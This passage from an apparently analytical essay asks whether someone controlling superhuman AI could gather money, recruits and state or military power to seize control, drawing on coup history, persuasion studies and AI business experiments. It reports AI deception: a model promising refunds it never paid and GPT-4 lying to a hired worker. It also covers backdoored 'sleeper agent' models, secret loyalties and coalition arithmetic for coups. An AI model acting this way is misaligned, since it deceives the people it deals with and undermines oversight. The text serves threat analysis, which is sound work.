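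Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With the money from the listing and the private sale, that comes to about $237 billion before fees and later spending, or between a quarter and a half of what it has promised to pay. It can't cancel many of these contracts, and some require payment whether or not it uses the computers. One set of agreements, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

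These commitments help a controller because computing power is one of the things he needs, but he can't redirect the money to factories or weapons.

The chief executive's own fortune is even smaller. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, and have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Even without the pledge, a founder who tried to sell billions of dollars of shares at once would lower the price and alarm other shareholders.

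### What AI has earned on its own

AI companies earn billions, but they rely on thousands of employees and on customers who decide what the AI should do. An outsider would want the AI to find work, do it and collect payment with little help. Several experiments have tested parts of this.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The AI chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The AI sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked and turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

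A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models, better tools for tracking stock and an AI manager. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses mostly disappeared. But when *Wall Street Journal* staff tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away most of its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in the red.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation of the same kind of business. In its second version, the AI starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can, while some suppliers try to overcharge it. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 made some of its money by promising customers refunds and not paying them, so an AI asked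 only for profit might run a business dishonestly even if its controller didn't tell it to.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI systems on real freelance jobs. It contains 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. On average, each project had taken people 29 hours and cost about $630. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and would have earned about $1,700 of a possible $144,000.

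Trading contests use real money but are harder to interpret. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran for about 17 days in October and November 2025, six AI models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek about 5%, while GPT-5 lost more than 60%. Over so short a period, a trader's yearly return would have to be about nine times its yearly volatility for us to be reasonably sure the result wasn't luck, and almost no trader achieves that. The contest therefore shows that these models could lose money quickly, but it provides very little evidence about which of them trades best.

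AI models have improved a lot since these tests, and superhuman AI could by definition do nearly all the freelance jobs. The tests are more useful for showing what an AI-run business has to get right besides the work. The shops lost money because customers talked the AI into bad deals, and an outsider's AI would face far more determined people than Anthropic's employees.

Even an AI that made no such mistakes would need time to grow. Anthropic's revenue increased about twelvefold in 2025, doubling roughly every three and a half months. At that pace, someone who started with $1,000 would need about five and a half years to reach $1 billion. If his money doubled every month, he would need 20 months. An outsider might manage this at first, when he needs only a few good trades or clients, but growth should slow as he uses up the best opportunities.

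### What investors get in return

People who supply money usually want some control over it. Shareholders vote, directors can dismiss a chief executive, and lenders can set conditions or demand repayment. Tax authorities see a company's profits and banks see its payments, which may help someone notice that it is building up resources.

Anthropic's share structure shows that an eager market can lead investors to accept very little control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before listing, describes a single special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders but no right to profits. Large business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Anthropic warned that this structure may make it hard for shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026).

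But the structure doesn't put one person in charge. The seven founders control the special share by majority vote. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. The special share also eventually disappears if fewer than three founders remain involved, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A chief executive who wanted to use such a company to seize power would have to persuade or deceive several colleagues.

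He would also have to deceive outsiders. Anthropic's prospectus runs to about 400 pages and describes its finances, suppliers and ownership. Once listed, a company has to publish audited accounts every year, so a chief executive couldn't easily hide tens of billions of dollars spent on robots or weapons. But he might explain the spending as a new line of business, and investors who expected to profit might even welcome it.

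Suppliers can influence a company even if they have no vote in it. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. If either company became worried about how Anthropic was using the computers it supplies, it would have more leverage than an ordinary shareholder.

Borrowing avoids giving up shares, but lenders want evidence that they will be repaid. OpenAI has considered raising debt, and its lack of a credit rating could make that more expensive. An outsider with no assets would find it even harder to borrow.

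### The bill for power

How much money is enough depends on what the controller wants to buy. The table compares some of the sums above with three possible purchases. The robot price is an assumption and excludes the cost of building the factories.

| Money available or needed | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Cash from Anthropic's operations, first nine months of 2026 | $6.6 billion |
| New money from Anthropic's listing and private share sale | $105 billion |
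| TSMC's planned investment in chip factories in Arizona | $165 billion |
| Ten million robots at $50,000 each | $500 billion |
| United States military spending in 2024 | $1 trillion |

A leading AI company could afford a large robotics business if its investors agreed. It couldn't match American military spending for even one year without raising much more money or multiplying its profits many times. A controller may not need to match it, since a coup uses forces that someone else has paid for. But today's AI revenues are far too small if he intends to build a rival force or own a substantial part of the world's physical capital.

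The American government already spends more than enough money, but the president needs Congress to approve the spending. Presidents can sometimes get around this requirement. In 2019 Donald Trump declared a national emergency and redirected $3.6 billion of military construction money to a border wall, which led to years of litigation. AI might find more ways to do this and write better legal arguments for them, but it would still be hard to move hundreds of billions of dollars this way without a fight in Congress or the courts.

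A chief executive's main difficulty is getting permission to spend the company's money on something other than its business, while an outsider has to get the money first. The outsider could probably earn his first millions faster than he could win an election or gain an army officer's trust, because small deals require little trust and he can try again after one fails. To reach hundreds of billions, he would almost certainly need investors or a large company, and he would then face many of the same checks as the chief executive.

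Money is therefore probably the easiest of the missing assets to start obtaining, and the one where AI's help is easiest to demonstrate. However, it is useful only if people will sell what the controller wants. With $50 billion, he could pay half a million people $100,000 each for a year, but he would still have to persuade them to take the job and follow his orders.

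## Could it persuade or hire enough people?

A controller who has money still needs people. He may want the public to change its opinion, donors or voters to act on an opinion, workers to do jobs without knowing what the jobs are for, or accomplices to knowingly risk prison or death. An AI would pursue all of these through what looks like one skill, talking to people, but the people stand to lose very different amounts. Someone who changes his mind about housing policy loses nothing, whereas an officer who joins a failed coup may spend his life in prison.

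The help someone needs to seize power depends on the route they take. Someone who plans to win an election and then remove the limits on his office first needs votes. A company building up money and robots needs employees, most of whom could believe they are doing ordinary work. A coup needs a few people who know the plan and hold the right positions, a larger number who follow orders, and a very large number who stay at home. Nearly every route also includes an openly unlawful act, such as ignoring a court or arresting opponents, and the people who carry it out will know what they are doing. Unless machines can do that work, the controller needs some knowing accomplices, and there is less evidence that AI could secure them than there is for the other kinds of help.

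### Changing minds in conversation

Researchers have mostly studied changes in opinion, which are the easiest to measure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. Average agreement was 9.4 points higher than among people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

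The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than one point. These results don't support the idea that an AI persuades people by tailoring its words to each person, at least on political questions.

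Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. If that trend continued, superhuman AI would be more persuasive than today's models but still couldn't talk people into whatever it wanted. The trend may not hold, because training methods mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

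Training an AI to persuade also costs little. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and added a second model that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. An outsider could therefore have a persuasive AI without stealing one, but so could his opponents.

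### AI against champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The team came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

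| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI was on average.

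The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited it to messages of similar length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Speed helps a controller less with the people he needs most. It is very useful for writing to millions of voters, but a general asked to join a coup would probably take days to decide and want to talk face to face. Nobody has shown that AI beats experts under those conditions.

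Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same statements again. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A controller who relied on opinion would have to time his campaign well or keep talking to people, and no one yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

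### From an opinion to a donation or a vote

People often hold an opinion without acting on it, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. In their last experiment, participants talked with either an AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

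Votes may be harder to change than opinions on policy. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a tenth of voters talk with a persuasive AI and, generously, that each point on the researchers' scale becomes a percentage point of votes. An effect of 12.9 points then raises the candidate's vote share by 1.3 points and his margin over a single opponent by 2.6. If only 1.9 points of the effect remain by election day, the margin rises by 0.4. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point, so even the smaller effect could decide a close contest, though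 neither would bring an unknown candidate to power.

The harder part is reaching a tenth of the voters. In an American presidential election, that means getting about 15 million people to each spend around 14 minutes in political conversation, which the researchers paid their participants to do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages tend to differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The chief executive of a leading AI company is unusually well placed to reach voters, because hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots each week. A head of state can get public attention too, but seldom through long private conversations. An outsider would have to buy access or get past the identity checks that online platforms use to block automated accounts.

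### Workers who do not know the purpose

Employers don't need to persuade workers of a cause if the workers don't know what it is. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, and most learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that they had been enriching uranium. They had good reasons not to ask, since their government had told them the work would help win the war. A private employer could not count on so much trust, but he could give most of his staff a harmless explanation. It might be true at the time, as when workers build delivery robots and someone later changes the software to give them another use.

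AI systems have already hired people for small jobs. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers suggested the site and carried out many of the steps, so the model did not arrange the job alone. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly for errands such as collecting a parcel or going to a meeting. A *Wired* journalist who offered his services there earned nothing, and much of the work on offer was publicity for AI start-ups. Hiring people is therefore already technically easy for AI systems, but these examples fall far short of a secret workforce.

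People can also refuse an AI. In an institute's test in July 2026, an agent pressed the maintainer of an open-source software project, who refused. One refusal doesn't show how often people would give in, and an employer offering well-paid, apparently innocent work doesn't need to press anyone.

Some people will even commit crimes for an employer they have never met. In 2024, Dylan Earl, a British man, arranged an arson attack on a London warehouse for the Russian mercenary group Wagner, which had recruited him through the messaging service Telegram. An AI could hold such conversations with thousands of people at once. But Earl received a 17-year sentence, several accomplices also went to prison, and the fire had little effect on British policy. Such recruits can do damage, but they have no authority and little reason to be loyal.

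The controller also can't rely on his helpers' ignorance once his plan becomes public. On 20 July 1944, officers plotting against Hitler told Major Otto Ernst Remer that Hitler was dead and ordered him to seal off the government quarter in Berlin. Remer obeyed until Joseph Goebbels put him on the telephone to Hitler, and then turned his troops against the plotters. People who help because they misunderstand the situation may change sides as soon as they understand it, which is likely to happen when the controller needs them most.

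### Recruits who know the risk

We can learn little from the persuasion experiments about recruiting conspirators, and no ethics committee would approve a realistic test. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. They had nothing to fear from changing their minds and no reason to go to the police. An officer invited to join a coup has not agreed to listen, may suspect a trap, and commits a serious crime if he accepts. He also has to believe that enough others will join.

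Research on other risky causes suggests that agreeing with a cause is often not enough to make someone join it. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had been accepted as volunteers to help register Black voters in Mississippi in the summer of 1964, when volunteers risked beatings and murder. He compared those who went with those who withdrew. Both groups strongly supported the cause, but those who went had more experience of activism, belonged to more organisations, and had closer ties to other volunteers. If coups are similar, an AI that convinced an officer that the government was bad would still have to find him comrades he trusted.

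An AI might build trust itself over months of conversation. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and it had responded encouragingly when he described himself as an assassin. Chail was mentally ill, and the court found that he had thought of the attack before he met the chatbot. The case suggests an AI can strengthen someone's resolve to take a terrible risk. However, people open to that kind of influence may be isolated or unwell, and few are likely to command troops.

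AI could probably help a controller more with the practical side of recruitment. It could study what officials have written and said, estimate who is angry, ambitious or in debt, and advise on what to offer them, though officials' private loyalties would still be hard to discover. It might also handle so much of the planning that fewer people would need to know about it.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

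A controller might not need to recruit everyone in advance if early successes brought him allies. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that European conquerors won allies this way in the early sixteenth century with a fairly modest advantage. He was disputing the view that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined.

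Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, by 1521. In the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so roughly 99% of his army were allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor and ruled for a time through him and other local figures. Afonso de Albuquerque also relied on local allies when he captured important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops.

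Better weapons and ships helped all three men. But Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, largely because they had more experience of conquest. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover a "diplomatic process" of getting people to obey. A conqueror presents himself as the leader everyone can expect others to unite behind, wins a battle, and fights the next one with the allies he has gained. An AI that gave its controller a similar advantage in strategy and diplomacy might help him gain allies in the same way.

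Critics replied that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived and helped to start a civil war over the succession. Smallpox also struck Tenochtitlan before the final siege. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three histories. He has a reasonable case on Mexico, where Cortés gained his most important ally in 1519, the year before smallpox arrived. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, though he was capturing ports, not trying to rule whole empires. In Peru, it is hard to separate Pizarro's skill from the effects of the epidemic and the war.

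A more serious problem for the comparison is that Cortés exploited old hatreds between peoples who already had armies. *Native conquistadors* (2021), an Oxford University Press article by an archaeologist of the region, argues that the Spanish invasion would have been impossible without local allies. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They first fought the Spaniards, then gave them food, shelter, local knowledge and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. A modern controller would need an equally bitter division and an organised side that wanted his help.

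The allies also misunderstood what they were agreeing to. A ruling city in central Mexico usually demanded tribute but let subject cities manage their own affairs, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect the direct control that Spain later imposed. A political party or a group of investors could make a similar mistake if they supported the controller of a superhuman AI expecting to restrain him later, as they had restrained others.

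*Myths of military revolution* argues that the innovations that transformed warfare within Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. It says that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states outside Europe. If that is right, small forces succeeded where opponents were divided or did not care enough to stop them. A controller trying to take over a large modern state would be challenging the kind of opponent that most European adventurers avoided.

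The three men also had support from home. Spain and Portugal sent reinforcements, most of all to Afonso. A Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and took over the survivors. Kokotajlo says that home countries contributed only a small part of their strength, but he grants that claiming to represent a great king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. An outsider has nothing comparable to the standing that a head of state already has.

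Perhaps the closest precedent for a chief executive is the East India Company's victory at Plassey, in Bengal, in 1757. Robert Clive led about 3,000 men against an army of about 50,000. He had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the opposing commanders, who kept his troops out of the battle and afterwards became ruler of Bengal. Clive needed one important person to stay out of the fight, but the company had its own soldiers, and Mir Jafar was already ambitious.

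### The smallest workable coalition

The smallest workable coalition is the smallest group of people who could carry out a plan if they all cooperated. Debate about this number grew in 2026, after Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company limited access to selected organisations. Some people concerned about AI-enabled coups argued that a plotter with such a model would need fewer accomplices. Hacking that once took a skilled team might take one or two people with the right AI, and a well-timed disruption might tip a political crisis in their favour.

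Superhuman AI could replace nearly all the people who contribute skills to a plot, such as planners, lawyers, analysts, programmers and writers. The case that it could replace people who contribute authority or force is much weaker. Disabling a ministry's computers, for example, wouldn't make its staff obey a new minister. In February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 armed men captured the lower house of the Spanish parliament and held its members overnight. That was enough to create a crisis, but the coup collapsed because most of the army stayed loyal after the king condemned it on television.

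Even a partial reduction could matter, because each new recruit adds risk. Suppose a controller approaches people one at a time. Each accepts with probability a, reports him with probability r, or refuses and stays silent. If the decisions are independent, the chance of gaining k recruits before anyone reports him is

P = (a / (a + r))^k

The table assumes that 30% of the people he approaches accept. These rates are invented to show how the formula behaves.

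| Recruits needed | Chance of success if 10% report him | Chance of success if 1% report him |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 91% |
| 10 | 6% | 72% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 4% |

AI could help by reducing the number of recruits needed and by choosing people who are less likely to report the approach. If it cut the number from ten to three and the reporting rate from 10% to 1%, the chance of success would rise from 6% to 91%. A plan that still needed a hundred knowing accomplices would probably fail even with excellent selection, and recruits who accept may still talk later. So AI would help most with plans that a handful of people could almost carry out without it.

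Plans that need only a few people's help are mostly open to those who already have power. A head of state may need only a few senior officials, because thousands of others will carry out orders that look lawful. A chief executive may need a few engineers with access to the AI's training. An outsider would have to win over people with the authority he lacks, even if AI replaced his programmers.

### When the targets have AI too

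The people a controller wants to win over will probably have AI advisers of their own. An adviser could warn an official that a flattering new contact wanted something, or tell a freelancer that a series of odd jobs made sense only as part of a crime. It could also check facts, which people find hard to do during a conversation. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. None of those participants had an AI helping them, so the results may overstate how well AI could persuade people who have that help.

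Competing persuaders would further weaken a controller's campaign. If every party, company and pressure group uses a similar AI, a voter who hears one well-informed argument will soon hear the reply, and the effects may largely cancel out. A controller with a much better AI would keep some advantage, but larger models are only modestly more persuasive, which suggests the advantage might be small in political arguments. A bigger advantage might come from using the AI to decide whom to approach and when.

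But equal access to AI does not guarantee a fair contest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could decide which positions their AI will argue for. The chief executive of a company whose AI advised much of the government could influence both the people making an offer and the people considering it. Officials could protect themselves by consulting AI from several developers, as long as those developers were independent of one another.

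AI advisers also protect people better from lies than from good offers. If a controller really can make someone rich, promote him or shield him from prosecution, an adviser that cares only about its user's interests may tell him to accept. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power, but people could look for a model without that training. A head of state has the most to offer, since he can often promote officials and, in some countries, pardon them. An outsider can pay people now but can only promise offices and protection he does not yet control.

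## Could it win over the state and the armed forces?

A modern state already has most of what a controller lacks. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, collects trillions of dollars a year in taxes, and has courts and officials who treat its orders as binding. A controller who built a private rival would have to create all this while the state tried to stop him. A controller who captured the state would need to control only the people or systems whose instructions everyone else follows, and he could begin with donations, advice and contracts that are legal and look ordinary.

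Capturing a state is difficult because constitutions divide authority among leaders, legislatures and courts so that nobody can take all of it at once. A controller may also lose his legitimacy when people see how he got it. For example, soldiers who obey a president because he won an election may stop obeying him if he cancels the next one.

AI could help a controller capture a state through influence, dependence or delegation. Influence means using lobbying, legal argument and campaign money to get favourable decisions from officials and legislators. Dependence means a government can't function without one supplier. Delegation means giving AI systems the work of soldiers and officials who could have refused an order.

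### Lobbying, lawsuits and campaign money

A superhuman AI could write a separate briefing for every legislator, draft the bill it recommended and answer each objection within minutes. But legislators hear from lobbyists on several sides, and they also care about their party, donors and voters. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. The most common result was no change in policy. AI would therefore probably help more with blocking a law than with passing one. That suits a chief executive who mainly wants the government to leave his company alone, but not an outsider who needs something from it.

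AI companies and their leaders already spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, said it had raised more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports more regulation. Anthropic had earlier backed SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans.

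These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic took in about $20 million in revenue every four hours, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. The research group OpenSecrets put total spending on the 2024 federal elections at around $16 billion, so a company with superhuman AI might one day outspend everyone else. But votes are harder to buy than advertisements. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money seeking the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and won only American Samoa. The industry's money is also divided for now, because its leaders want different laws.

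Legal argument would help a head of state most. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could examine every opponent's taxes, permits and old contracts, and prosecute them while ignoring the same offences by others. Each case might be lawful on its own. Opponents could use AI lawyers too, and judges would still decide, but an opponent defending twenty cases would have less time to campaign.

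### Relying on one supplier

During a public quarrel in June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that his rocket company, SpaceX, would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, then withdrew the threat within hours. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the government couldn't do without most of them, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The government's dependence on SpaceX protected Musk's business but did not let him dictate the president's decisions.

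A supplier's leverage depends on how much the government would lose without it and how long a replacement would take. If losing an AI service would cost a government $2 billion a month and replacing it would take 18 months, breaking with the supplier would cost $36 billion. If another company could take over in a month, the break would cost $2 billion, and the supplier would have little leverage.

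A quicker option for the government may be to seize the data centres and keep the software running. A supplier that could expect this would gain little by threatening to withdraw. But seizure would work only if the AI served the government as well as it had served the supplier, and officials might have no way to check.

Armed forces could also come to depend on a supplier to check its own work. Forethought worries most about a company with a large lead, because such a company could become both the main supplier of AI for designing military systems and the only organisation able to inspect those systems. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy from several independent AI projects.

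### Bargaining between Washington and the AI companies

In its disputes with Anthropic in 2026, the American government showed that it could seriously harm a leading AI company at short notice, but this was a company whose AI it could replace.

Anthropic's dispute with the defence department began over a contract, when the company refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally applied to firms linked to foreign adversaries. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had publicly applied it to an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation in one case, but an appeals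 court refused to suspend it in the other.

Both sides had some leverage. Trump gave the department six months to stop using Claude, which suggests the department could not switch immediately. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break, with limits it described as similar. Forethought had hoped that terms of service would restrain governments, since a buyer can't change them alone. The dispute suggests that a buyer can punish a supplier for insisting on its terms and look for another, so such limits are much stronger if every capable supplier insists on them.

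In June the government went further and forced Anthropic to withdraw its best public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more restricted model on which Fable 5 is based. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, and that the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

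The concern was that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The government said a trusted partner had found a way to do so, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed the flaw's severity but complied. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers, so a company's closest partners may be among the first to report a problem to the government.

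The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to address the models' security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models. They call the order the most significant American intervention so far in an AI company's operations, and say it raised legal questions about whether export controls can restrict access to a model. OpenAI acted without such an order. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, though it warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", NDTV Profit reports.

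So a chief executive who openly defied the government would be in a weak position today. The case is less reassuring about one who acted in secret. The order applied to foreign nationals, so under its terms American staff could still use the models inside the company, where a plot would probably begin. The government could also do without Fable 5, because Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models kept working. Giving such an order would be much harder if the government's own ministries and armed forces depended on the model.

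Other governments have less control. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) reports that British customers lost access too, and that the UK's AI minister said the pause had raised the issue of technological sovereignty. A country that relied on an American model would depend on both the model's developer and the US government.

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is weaker evidence of whether the government or the companies have more power, because it is voluntary. The companies made promises to the government but avoided duties that a court could enforce.

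### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Today, a leader who gives an unlawful order depends on other people to carry it out. Davidson noted in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Civil servants who doubt an order's legality can question it and delay. An AI trained for complete obedience would not refuse, question or delay an order.

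Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey their leaders blindly by default, because lawmakers, journalists and officers would want military AI to follow the law and would examine it closely. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that robots obey him. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should prevail if they conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

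Even careful designers would struggle to make an AI follow the law, because someone has to decide what the law means in a disputed case. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain a great deal of power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it might act on an unforeseen loophole. People handle this problem today partly by ignoring absurd rulings. Forethought notes that an army would be unlikely to obey a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the government and the legislature. Forethought suggests testing AI systems in advance on a huge number of unusual cases, which would help but could not cover everything.

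Delegating work to AI could weaken checks on the government even without involving the army. Part of an electoral commission's job is to refuse the government, and it can't do that if its staff are AI systems that follow the president's instructions. Strikes would also lose much of their force once AI could do the strikers' jobs.

### Secret loyalties

A chief executive who wanted military AI to obey him covertly would need it to have what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, a disposition to serve someone other than the system's apparent users. Today he would need skilled engineers to create one, and they might report the plot. Once AI systems do most AI research, he could have them do the work instead, and each generation of loyal systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. By the time a military inspected the final product, the loyalty might have been in the company's models for years.

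In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. A lasting loyalty to one person would be much more complex, because the AI would have to work out what that person wanted in situations nobody had planned for.

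Auditors have also had some success in detecting hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to see a model's internals, its training data and ideally the code that produced it. It warns that even this may not be enough if the company's AI is much better than the auditors' tools, because the model might recognise the tests and behave well during them.

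### Is it enough to have a few battalions?

Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so a plotter might need to control only part of an automated army. The reasons other forces stayed out of those coups are therefore important.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) gives the most detailed answer. Singh, a political scientist, interviewed coup participants in Ghana and compared coup attempts around the world. He argues that coups are usually coordination games, rather than battles won by the stronger side or elections in which officers back the side they prefer. Each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others, because otherwise he may have to fight his own comrades or face punishment for backing the loser. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it explains why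 so many coups begin at a radio station.

A little algebra shows how this works. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. He loses F if he joins and it fails, and S if he resists and it succeeds. Joining has the lower expected loss when

p > F / (F + S)

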